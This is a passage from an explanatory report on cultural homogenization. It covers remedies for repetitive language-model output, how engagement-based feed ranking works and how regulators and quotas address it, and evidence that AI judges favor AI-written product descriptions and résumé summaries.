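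The loss of quality looks modest. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models, where more elaborate versions even improved it. However, an AI judge gave these quality scores, and human raters scored only diversity. Generating extra answers also requires more computing. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), which selects a varied set from a large pool of answers, finds that producing the pool takes far more computing than choosing from it. A company that generates five answers to show one pays for roughly five times as much text.

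The main doubt about such methods is whether they produce new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor request on the same models and topics. The best one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that wording, one measure of the spread of answers nearly tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of those that could be classified, but far more answers were hard to classify than before.

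Wenger and Kenett saw something similar. When they told the models to be as original as possible and promised them $200 for the top score, diversity rose from 0.459 to 0.576, about two-fifths of the way to the human level. Telling the models to be bland and soulless also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the first increase surely comes from departing from the usual instructions and has little to do with creativity.

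For cultural variety in particular, having the model reason in several languages before it answers is more promising. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that combining answers reasoned in different languages covers more cultural knowledge and a wider range of values.

Anyone can use these methods in a chatbot, but few people will write special instructions to get a less ordinary metaphor. People using autocomplete in an email program usually can't use them at all. The provider can apply them by adding the instruction to the hidden text that precedes every conversation, or by rewriting requests before they reach the model. Product teams at AI companies and at the firms that build on their models could therefore make this change with little effort.

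### Changing how models are trained

Training could make variety the default, so that users wouldn't have to request it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) has the clearest numbers. Mode collapse is a model's tendency to repeat the same few answers. Skobelev and colleagues ask whether a model is as varied as a particular group of people, rather than whether it is varied in general.

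One measure of variety compares how often two of a model's answers match with how often two people's answers match. Suppose ten people name a favorite dish, and five choose curry, three choose noodles and two choose stew. The chance that two random draws match is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model says curry nine times in ten and noodles once, its chance is 0.82. Dividing 0.82 by 0.38 gives a ratio of about 2.2, so the model offers less than half as many effective choices as the people do. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model is as varied as the people, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it is more varied.

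Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on human answers from three large surveys, including the multinational World Values Survey. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, but with enough human data all four came close to 1, the human level. On programming tasks, some models started out too repetitive and others too varied, and training moved both kinds toward the human level. Theory also supports these results. The gap in matching probability can't exceed the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's answers are from the human ones, so a model that learns the human distribution well must also get its variety roughly right.

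The tests used multiple-choice surveys and short programs, which are very different from essays, and the models were tiny by current standards. The ratio also ignores content, so a model that answered "stew" nine times in ten would score the same as one that favored curry as strongly. A developer who later trained the model on human preferences could undo the improvement, because more ratings do not cancel out the raters' taste for typical text.

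An option that takes fewer resources is to put back part of what training removed. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) takes a finished model and restores some of its layers, the successive stages of its calculations, to their state before fine-tuning. In three model families, this produced the most diverse answers to open-ended questions of the methods compared, and the answers remained highly accurate. It also worked when combined with verbalized sampling. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead rewards quality and variety together during training and assigns different kinds of answer to different markers in the prompt.

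Only someone with a copy of the model's weights can do any of this. For closed models such as GPT or Claude, that is the developer. Outsiders such as universities or newspapers would therefore naturally test remedies on open models, whose weights they can download.

Collecting ratings from more countries is the most intuitive remedy for a Western slant, but it has the weakest evidence of a gain. Part of the difficulty is that developers usually use ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would score an answer, and then use its predictions to adjust the main model. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments of each answer or pair of answers and found that reward models followed human opinion less closely where people disagreed. If a developer pools Indian and American ratings into one score, the result may be a compromise that suits neither group. To avoid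 this, the system would have to keep the groups' preferences separate or learn each user's preferences.

Raters also can't prefer an answer that they never see. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), based on a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models did. The usual ways of collecting ratings missed this variation because the answers raters chose between were too similar. Asking the model for deliberately different answers helped considerably. This suggests varying the answers first and then recruiting international raters. Only developers could adopt this approach at scale. They would have to pay for many more ratings, and there is no established figure for its effect on quality.

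### Would public audits make companies act?

There is a good precedent for companies reducing a bias after outsiders measured it. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and they named the companies. The software was wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but far more often about darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

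| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 test | Same, 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

In 2018 the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, did about as badly as the three original companies had a year earlier. This is some evidence that the publicity mattered and that the whole industry wasn't simply improving. It wasn't a controlled experiment, since nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. Still, the three companies named in an audit by two researchers changed their products within about a year.

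Those audits could check the software's answers against a label on each photograph, but nobody can say how many metaphors for time a model ought to use. More variety is also not always better, since a chatbot should give everyone the same dose for the same medicine.

A comparison with people, like the one Skobelev and colleagues use, can partly replace the answer key. An auditor would choose a population, collect its answers and report how far each company's model falls short. But collecting human answers has become hard. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to gather human metaphors online but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Kumar and colleagues had to drop 172 of their 419 recruits, probably for similar reasons. Wenger and Kenett checked their results against tests that people had taken in person before chatbots were common, and such data may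 become the most trustworthy baseline available.

A company could also improve its score without fixing much. If the auditor used average similarity, slightly more varied wording would be enough, as the experiment with the startling poet shows.

A narrow audit looks more practical than a general one. An auditor could open several companies' writing assistants with settings for India, type "My favorite festival is", and record the first suggestion. If one company's assistant suggests Christmas every time, and only 3 of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas, the mismatch is easy to understand and to publish. The auditor could score each company on a hundred such questions about food, holidays, heroes and manners. The companies could then fix the mismatches, and the auditor could repeat the test a year later.

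Companies might, however, care less about sameness in their models' answers than they did about errors in face-analysis software. Customers want that software to be accurate, and a woman it classifies as a man can see the mistake. Users who get the same answer as everyone else don't notice, because they never see the other answers. Individual complaints can't embarrass companies over sameness, so an audit would have to, and no AI company is known to have changed a model in response to such an audit.

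### One company's idea of variety

One objection, even to a successful remedy, is that the company still chooses the range of answers. If it changes its chatbot to offer ten metaphors instead of one, a billion people might then draw on the same ten, which could be harder to notice than a single repeated answer.

Part of the reply is that the company doesn't have to choose the range itself. If it trains toward published answers from a real population, outsiders can check the result and publicly debate the political question of whether it chose the right population. Users can also ask for less typical answers through verbalized sampling, without the company's permission.

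The other remedy is to use assistants from several companies. In the essay experiment by Kumar and colleagues, some participants had two assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, with different roles. For creative essays, for example, one encouraged imagination and the other helped with structure. The similarity of ideas among these writers was 0.737, almost the same as the 0.735 for people working alone, and their essays were still better than unaided ones. However, more of them felt overwhelmed or confused.

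A result from Wenger and Kenett suggests that competition between companies does not solve the problem. On a longer list of objects, models from different companies had a diversity score of 0.445, barely higher than the 0.441 for five models from a single company, Meta. The benefit that Kumar and colleagues found may therefore have come from the two roles and not from the two companies. They did not test one company's model in both roles. That experiment would be easy to run and would show whether people need more companies or just a second point of view.

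## Can feeds be turned away from maximizing engagement?

More varied chatbot output helps culture only if people see it. On most platforms, a ranking system chooses what they see, mainly by predicting what each person will react to. Engineers can change the ranking easily, and experiments on real users show that a different ranking changes what appears in the feed, but the effects on attitudes are small. Nobody has measured the effect on culture, and companies often lose some of their users' time when they change the ranking.

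### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens X, the system gathers a few thousand posts that might interest them. For each post, a model estimates about sixty things, such as the chance that the user will like, reply to or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals near the top. X released the code in August 2026, which Slashdot discussed in *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 0.004 for each second of viewing.

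The table applies these weights to three invented posts and leaves out the other predictions.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected viewing | Score with X's weights | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if viewing time also counts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of her garden | 30% | 2% | 5 seconds | 0.27 | 0.19 | **0.17** |
| A stranger's attack on a political party | 6% | 10% | 20 seconds | **0.61** | 0.21 | 0.13 |
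| A film of a folk concert | 10% | 1% | 60 seconds | 0.34 | **0.30** | 0.06 |

With X's weights, the post with the attack ranks first because people often reply to attacks. If an engineer cuts the weight for replies from 5 to 1, the concert moves to the top. If the engineer also stops counting viewing time, the garden comes first and the concert last. The posts and the predictions are the same in all three rankings.

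The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people did. Reports have a weight of −234, but the popular claim that one report therefore cancels 468 likes is wrong. If the predicted chance that this user would report the attack were one in a thousand, the attack would lose 0.234 points and still come first.

Some of X's other settings affect variety more directly. The system multiplies a post's total score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. It can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. It also spreads out posts that are too similar. A single number, currently 0.65, sets the balance between a post's score and the variety of the feed, and lowering it would increase variety.

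Platforms often adjust such weights. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research center at New York University. A reply therefore had 54 times the weight of a like, and now has 10 times. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable because the models that make the predictions have also changed.

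The new 2026 formula has the drawback of counting every second that people pause over a post while scrolling. The 2023 version appeared to ignore these pauses. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, welcomed that in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, because rewarding pauses spreads trashy material that people can't help staring at.

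A ranking formula can also include goals other than engagement, and most already do. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2026) reproduces a simplified formula that subtracts points for probable clickbait, low-quality news and fake accounts. Brown argues that feeds frustrate people's considered wishes because they learn from behavior that is weak evidence of those wishes. Someone might watch every video of a street fight but wish they watched none. A feed that learns from such behavior can contribute to drift even when it predicts behavior perfectly.

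### Switching the ranking off

The simplest alternative is to show the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The study recruited more than 20,000 users on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change.

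A later experiment gives reason to doubt that ranking matters as little as this suggests. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some therefore turned the algorithm on for the first time in a while, and others turned it off.

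Turning the algorithm on shifted political opinions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users began following conservative activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts appeared in their chronological feeds too.

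If this explanation is right, Guess and colleagues may have switched the algorithm off too late to detect its effects. A better feed might also stop further drift without reversing any drift that had already happened. But the evidence comes from one platform in one summer, and the group that turned the algorithm on was fairly small, since only about 1,200 people had started with the chronological feed. Most of the differences among them would have been only somewhat unlikely to arise by chance.

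A chronological feed also isn't necessarily what people want. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, 806 users rated ten posts from each feed. They valued the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological feed's, but slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, even though it was moderately angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations). A defender of the company could fairly argue that the algorithm does a decent job with nonpolitical posts.

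Milli and colleagues then sorted the same posts by whether each user had said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting selection had less anger and hostility. The improvement came almost entirely from removing posts by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on opponents remained about as common. Replacing clicks with people's stated wishes might therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

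### Ranking for something else

Later experiments kept the algorithm and changed what it favored. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied users' exposure to hostile political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which came out in *Science* in 2025 under another title. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A browser extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the user's feed or, in a parallel experiment, inserted more of them.

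The 1,256 participants used X for ten days, the last seven with the altered feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Moving hostile posts down also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but that effect had gone by the final survey. Two degrees is a small change for an intervention that removed about 91% of such posts from view, but it happened within a week and matches roughly three years of the recent rise in hostility between Americans' two parties.

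The largest test so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition in which researchers proposed better ways to rank posts. Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) tested three winning entries and two methods of their own on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election, using a browser extension that rearranged participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. One method promoted compassionate and thoughtful posts, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed posts that went against political stereotypes, a fourth chose posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and a fifth added news from reliable sources.

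Taken together, the five methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees out of 100. The broader index of polarization fell by a tiny 0.027 standard deviations. Only two methods had a clear effect individually: promoting thoughtful posts while demoting outrage, and adding news. People did not become better informed, more empathetic toward opponents or happier, and their views on political violence did not change. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the added news and the posts that went against stereotypes.

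A permanent change may well have a larger effect than the experiment found. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, users' friends might share calmer posts too, and politicians and journalists might write differently to reach users. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to add to the benefit, but their experiment could not measure them.

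All five methods also relied on AI to find or judge posts. The fourth, for instance, used a language model to estimate what an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable. A company that adopted this method would leave more of its cultural judgments to an AI model and whatever preferences that model has.

The platforms lost less engagement than one might expect. Average use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X, so X's own ranking apparently did not maximize even the time people spent there. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is less encouraging. Their early version reports no significant change in engagement, but ScienceBlog's account of the version in *Science* and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* both report that people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less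 time on X and liked fewer posts. The safest reading is that a better feed usually reduces engagement slightly, with exceptions.

### Has anyone measured culture?

These experiments measured time, emotions and political attitudes, mostly in the United States around an election. None of them followed songs, jokes, writing styles or beliefs about how to live. The study by Gauthier and colleagues comes closer, because it shows which accounts people kept following after the algorithm stopped recommending them.

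Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The experiment measured what people think others find acceptable, which is closer to culture. Around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users each used one of three feeds for eight weeks. One maximized engagement, and one showed the newest posts first. The third reduced the influence of people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive conversations more likely.

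The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterward. Users of the engagement feed also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Users of the third feed judged this more accurately, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

This matters for drift because people often learn what is normal by watching what others seem to tolerate. A feed that makes rudeness look accepted could gradually lead more people to accept it. The experiment did not show this effect, however. The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared, and Bluesky's left-leaning users may not resemble users of other platforms.

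Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds can't fully capture how feeds affect culture, because much of that effect depends on how creators respond. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how creators move toward formats and topics that win engagement, such as emotional or sensational ones. For example, a songwriter who learns that listeners leave during a slow introduction may stop writing them. But each method in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reached only about 1,400 people, scattered across the country, so songwriters had no reason to change their songs for them.

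A better experiment would change the ranking for a whole community and then study what its members make. For example, a video platform could alter the feed for everyone who watches in Icelandic but not for those who watch in Faroese. After a year, researchers could compare the length, subjects and variety of new videos in the two languages. Only the platform could run this test. An outsider could do a weaker version now by recording each change in X's published weights and checking whether popular accounts begin to post differently. However, news events and other changes to X would make the results hard to interpret.

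### What European law can demand

The strongest general law on feeds is the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks from recommendation systems, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent auditor checks whether they comply, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

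The risks fall into four groups: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to health, children and well-being. Cultural drift isn't among them. The second group includes harm to media pluralism, which a determined regulator might stretch to cover some cultural drift, but nobody seems to have tried.

The Act also requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning it doesn't choose posts by analyzing the user's personal data. This option helps only the people who use it. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 76% were using X's default algorithmic feed, although a chronological one was available.

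Companies can also make a non-profiled feed inconvenient to use. Facebook and Instagram used to return people to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to respect users' choice. Meta said it would appeal. Still, a small organization persuaded a court to order a change to two of the world's largest feeds, which is an encouraging sign that a few more campaigners could make a difference.

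Enforcement by the Commission sped up in 2026. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the EU as testing the companies' own risk assessments, with particular attention to children's safety and addictive design. Three cases concern feeds:

- **TikTok, February.** The Commission's preliminary view was that endless scrolling can put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".
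- **Facebook and Instagram, July.** Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) covered the preliminary finding against Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, describes a demand to disable both features or face a fine of up to $12 billion. The case also covers personalized recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).
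- **TikTok again, November.** This case is about the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* objects to the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendations, and Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) treats the finding as a call to change the feed.

A preliminary finding is an accusation supported by evidence. The company can examine the file and respond, and the Commission can impose a fine only in a final decision. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers, not for how X ranks posts.

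The Commission has already ended one program that rewarded engagement. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave people points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened a case, and within four months TikTok had promised to withdraw the rewards program from the EU permanently. But the program was new and small, so TikTok gave up little by withdrawing it.

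The cases have also focused more on how long people keep watching than on what they watch. Without infinite scroll, a teenager might spend 40 minutes on TikTok instead of 60. That would probably be good for the teenager, but if the ranking stayed the same, the same kinds of video would succeed. The November case could affect culture more because it concerns the recommendations. But it is still about harm to users, and a feed might satisfy the Commission while promoting the same few styles of harmless video.

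### What quotas did for songs and films

Governments have tried to influence the mix of culture directly, usually through quotas, for much longer than they have regulated feeds.

| Rule | What it requires | What makes a work count |
|---|---|---|
| French radio, since 1996 | Normally at least 40% of popular songs, half of them from new artists or new releases | French lyrics |
| Canadian radio, since 1971 | At first 30% of songs, now normally 35% of popular ones | Usually two of four Canadian elements: music, artist, performance and lyrics |
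| Streaming services in the EU, under a 2018 directive | At least 30% of the catalog, with some prominence for these works | European origin, mainly with authors and workers who live in Europe |

Quotas can change what broadcasters offer, since an official can count songs and withhold a license. But a station can meet its quota by playing the required songs late at night, so France and Canada both have rules about when those songs are played. French stations could also meet the quota by repeating a few hits. Since 2016, if the ten most-played French-language songs make up more than half of a station's French-language plays, the extra plays don't count.

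It is harder to tell whether quotas changed what people like. The economists Fernando Ferreira and Joel Waldfogel studied pop charts from 22 countries since 1960 and found that listeners' preference for domestic music had risen sharply in the most recent decade of their data. They thought radio quotas might explain part of the increase. Their caution is warranted because governments did not adopt quotas at random, and a government that protects its music on the radio often also pays for recordings and tours.

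The European streaming rule provides even less assurance that people will watch European titles, because its 30% quota applies only to the catalog. A service could meet it with cheap old films that hardly anyone opens. To prevent this, the directive also requires services to give European titles prominence, but it doesn't define how much is enough. The prominence requirement is the part most relevant to feeds, because a film's place on the home screen depends on the same kind of ranking as a post's place on X.

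Canada, which has had quotas for Canadian content for half a century, chose to regulate the results of ranking but not the algorithm. Its Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the regulator require services to make Canadian works easier to find, but forbids it from ordering them to use a particular algorithm.

Another weakness of quotas as a remedy for commercial pressure is that they change which works compete for a place, but not what they compete on. A French station with a 40% quota still chooses the French songs that keep the most people listening. A video platform that had to fill a third of its feed with Icelandic videos would presumably choose the most gripping ones. A quota can keep a language or a local industry from disappearing without removing the pressure toward shock, speed and familiarity.

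The quotas also raise the question of whether a work needs a human author, which legislators had no reason to consider in 1971. The French radio rule is based on a song's language, so an AI-generated song with French lyrics could meet the basic test. The Canadian radio and European streaming rules refer to the nationality or residence of the people involved. They were written with human authors in mind, but they don't clearly exclude a work that one resident made by typing a prompt.

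Canada's regulator has gone further for film and television. In November 2025, it updated its definition of Canadian content to require that people, not AI systems, fill the key creative positions that help a production qualify. This is the clearest human-authorship condition in any of these quota systems. Campaigners elsewhere could copy the rule, but it doesn't cover feeds, and there is no evidence yet of its effect. It may also be hard to enforce, because the regulator would have to detect when a screenwriter has signed a script that a chatbot mostly wrote.

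### A measurable lever in reluctant hands

Commercial pressure does well on two of the three tests of tractability. Researchers can measure how a remedy changes what people see, how long they stay and how they feel about political opponents, although they still need a measure of culture. It is also clear who can make the change, because the platform sets the feed's ranking weights.

The precedents are mixed. Quotas show that a government can change the supply of culture for decades, but they did not have to change what broadcasters were trying to maximize. The nearest precedent for changing that goal is Facebook's angry-face reaction, which the company once gave five times the weight of a like. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in 2020. According to internal documents that the *Washington Post* reported in 2021, people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content,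 and their activity on Facebook did not fall. This suggests that a company can correct part of its ranking when doing so does not reduce people's activity.

Platforms are harder to move when changing the feed would lose them money. Suppose a platform with $100 billion in annual revenue expects a better feed to reduce that by 2%, or $2 billion a year. The largest possible fine is $6 billion. If the company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying that fine in a given year, the expected fine is $600 million, and waiting is cheaper. These numbers are invented, and the Commission can add daily penalties when a company ignores a decision. But the example shows why a regulator's power to impose a huge fine may achieve little while final decisions are rare.

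Regulators could change platforms' calculation by making a penalty more likely, or researchers could do so by finding rankings that lose less engagement. The second approach looks more promising than it did a few years ago. The Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which reports an experiment on three platforms, presents its result as relevant to product design as well as policy. A product manager is more likely to listen to that argument than to an appeal to conscience. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a feed spreading attention among more creators may lose engagement today but help the platform in the long run by keeping creators from leaving. Their case is theoretical, and a manager with quarterly targets may not wait that long.

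Both approaches favor modest changes. A company might accept a ranking that cuts daily use by 20 seconds, but it will resist one that halves the time people spend, even if they would be glad later. No experiment has shown that the modest changes are large enough to matter for culture.

### Should governments influence culture at all?

The most serious objection to legal remedies is that they let the state help decide what people read and hear. A government that can order a platform to favor "constructive" posts can also use that power to suppress criticism of itself. Even a well-meaning ministry might favor respectable culture over strange or offensive work that later turns out to matter, and its powers would pass to whoever won the next election. American law is also an obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its feed as constitutionally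 protected expression, although it did not decide whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behavior.

Quotas show that the worry is reasonable, because someone has to define which culture deserves protection, and the definition can produce odd results. In 1991 Canada's regulator ruled that songs on a hit album by Bryan Adams, one of the country's most famous singers, did not count as Canadian because he had written them with a British producer. The regulator later changed the rule.

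The best reply to concerns about state interference is that feeds aren't neutral now. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organizations, and voters had no say in that. A few companies already influence culture on a scale that would alarm people if a government did it. Leaving the ranking alone is therefore also a choice about who has influence, though this doesn't justify giving officials the same power.

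The reply is strongest for rules that don't require anyone to judge content. Officials can order a platform to keep a user's choice of feed, switch off autoplay or publish its weights without deciding which posts are good. The reply is weaker for rules that favor a language or nationality, and weakest for an order to promote "healthy" conversation, as some of the rankings in the experiments did. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms designed to change attitudes raise serious ethical and political questions, even when the aim is as mild as reducing hatred between parties.

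A law could also let users choose how their feeds are ranked by requiring large platforms to accept rankings from outsiders, as Bluesky does. A user could then take a feed from a newspaper, a library or a group of folk musicians, and neither the state nor the platform would decide what belonged in it. Brady's team built and tested its feeds on Bluesky without needing a platform's permission, so the arrangement works technically. Its weakness, as with the EU's unprofiled feed, is that most people keep the default.

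## Do AI curators favor AI-made content, and can that be corrected?

A feed that no longer ranked posts by engagement would need another way to rank them, and companies increasingly use language models for this. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, report that the language model Grok was ranking X's feeds by November 2025, and that Bluesky has launched a tool that uses Claude to build a feed from a user's description. Employers and search engines use related systems. In most tests these systems favor AI-written text, strongly for product descriptions and résumés and mildly in search. Researchers can reduce the bias in the laboratory, but they have rarely measured how much a correction reduces accuracy, and no company is known to use one.

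### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models wrote competing descriptions of the same items, and the same five models then acted as judges. A judge saw both versions and had to recommend one. It saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

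The comparison is fair only if both versions contain the same facts. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's text to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, the models wrote abstracts from the full text, with a word limit to match the originals. The film test controls for this less well because the models received only a title and a year and had to recall the plot, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

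Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, also chose between versions without knowing who had written them. Their choices are the baseline for measuring AI–AI bias, which the table lists as the gap.

| Item | AI writer | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
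| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

The product result is hard to dismiss because people and models leaned in opposite directions. With GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, the models had the same preference as people, but more strongly. However, the human judges were only six research assistants, not shoppers spending their own money. Two judges with unusual tastes could move the human average by ten points, which might account for most of a 12-point gap but only a small part of a 53-point gap. The journal later published a letter about the wider implications for decision-making systems, and a reply in which Laurito and colleagues discussed the datasets and the human judges.

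The models also tended to choose by position, which hides part of their bias toward AI text. GPT-4 picked whichever film came first in 73% of its choices. In Żatuchin's reanalysis of the data, order alone decided 40% of the items in a typical run, with the model choosing the same position in both orders. Those choices split evenly between human and AI text, so they pull the result toward 50%. Suppose order decides 40 of 100 items, and the model prefers the AI version in 54 of the other 60. Its overall rate is (20 + 54)/100 = 74%, although it picks the AI version 90% of the time when order doesn't decide the choice. A shopping assistant would normally see a list only once, so a seller's position in the list could affect its choice as much as the wording does.

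### One taste or many?

If each model favored only its own prose, competition between AI companies would distribute the advantage among different listings, because a listing that lost with one assistant might win with another. But if the models favor the same kind of prose, the same listings win with every assistant.

Because the same five models wrote and judged the texts, Żatuchin could test for self-preference separately from a general preference for AI text. The analysis accounted for differences in how appealing each model's writing was and how strongly each judge favored AI text in general. On products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across products, papers and films together, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The study would almost certainly have detected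 an advantage of 5 points, but it can't rule out one of 2 or 3.

Other studies that Żatuchin reviews do find favoritism within model families, usually of 3 to 12 points, but this is far smaller than the shared preference on products. The study that identified what AI search engines favor, so that websites could adapt, found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of their preferences. Switching to another company's assistant would therefore do little for a writer whose style the first one ranked low.

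All five models in the original experiment date from before 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to rank five real product pages in response to a shopper's question. They then altered one of the pages. It fell in the ranking when they replaced its brand and product names with invented ones, but hardly moved when they kept the facts and rewrote the prose in styles meant to appeal to AI systems.

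This test compares versions of company web pages, some of which may have been AI-written originally, so it doesn't directly repeat the earlier comparison of human and AI writers. Still, it suggests that prose matters less when a model can also use a full page and a familiar name. In a separate audit of three AI search engines, Monaco and colleagues also found a preference for familiar names, with the engines citing the best-known fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. If the same holds for bands and novelists, newcomers would struggle whether a human or an AI wrote their blurbs.

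### A new summary on an old résumé

The largest measured preferences come from hiring. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 human-written résumés and had language models replace only the opening summary, the few sentences in which applicants describe themselves. They then asked a model to pick the stronger of two summaries of the same person, one written by a human and one by the model itself.

The bias score is the percentage of the time a model picked its own summary minus the percentage of the time it picked the human one. GPT-4o's score of 82% means that it picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%, while an unbiased judge would score zero. The larger models scored between 67% and 82% even after an adjustment for length, tone, vocabulary and other rough signs of quality. The smallest models showed much less bias, and one showed none.

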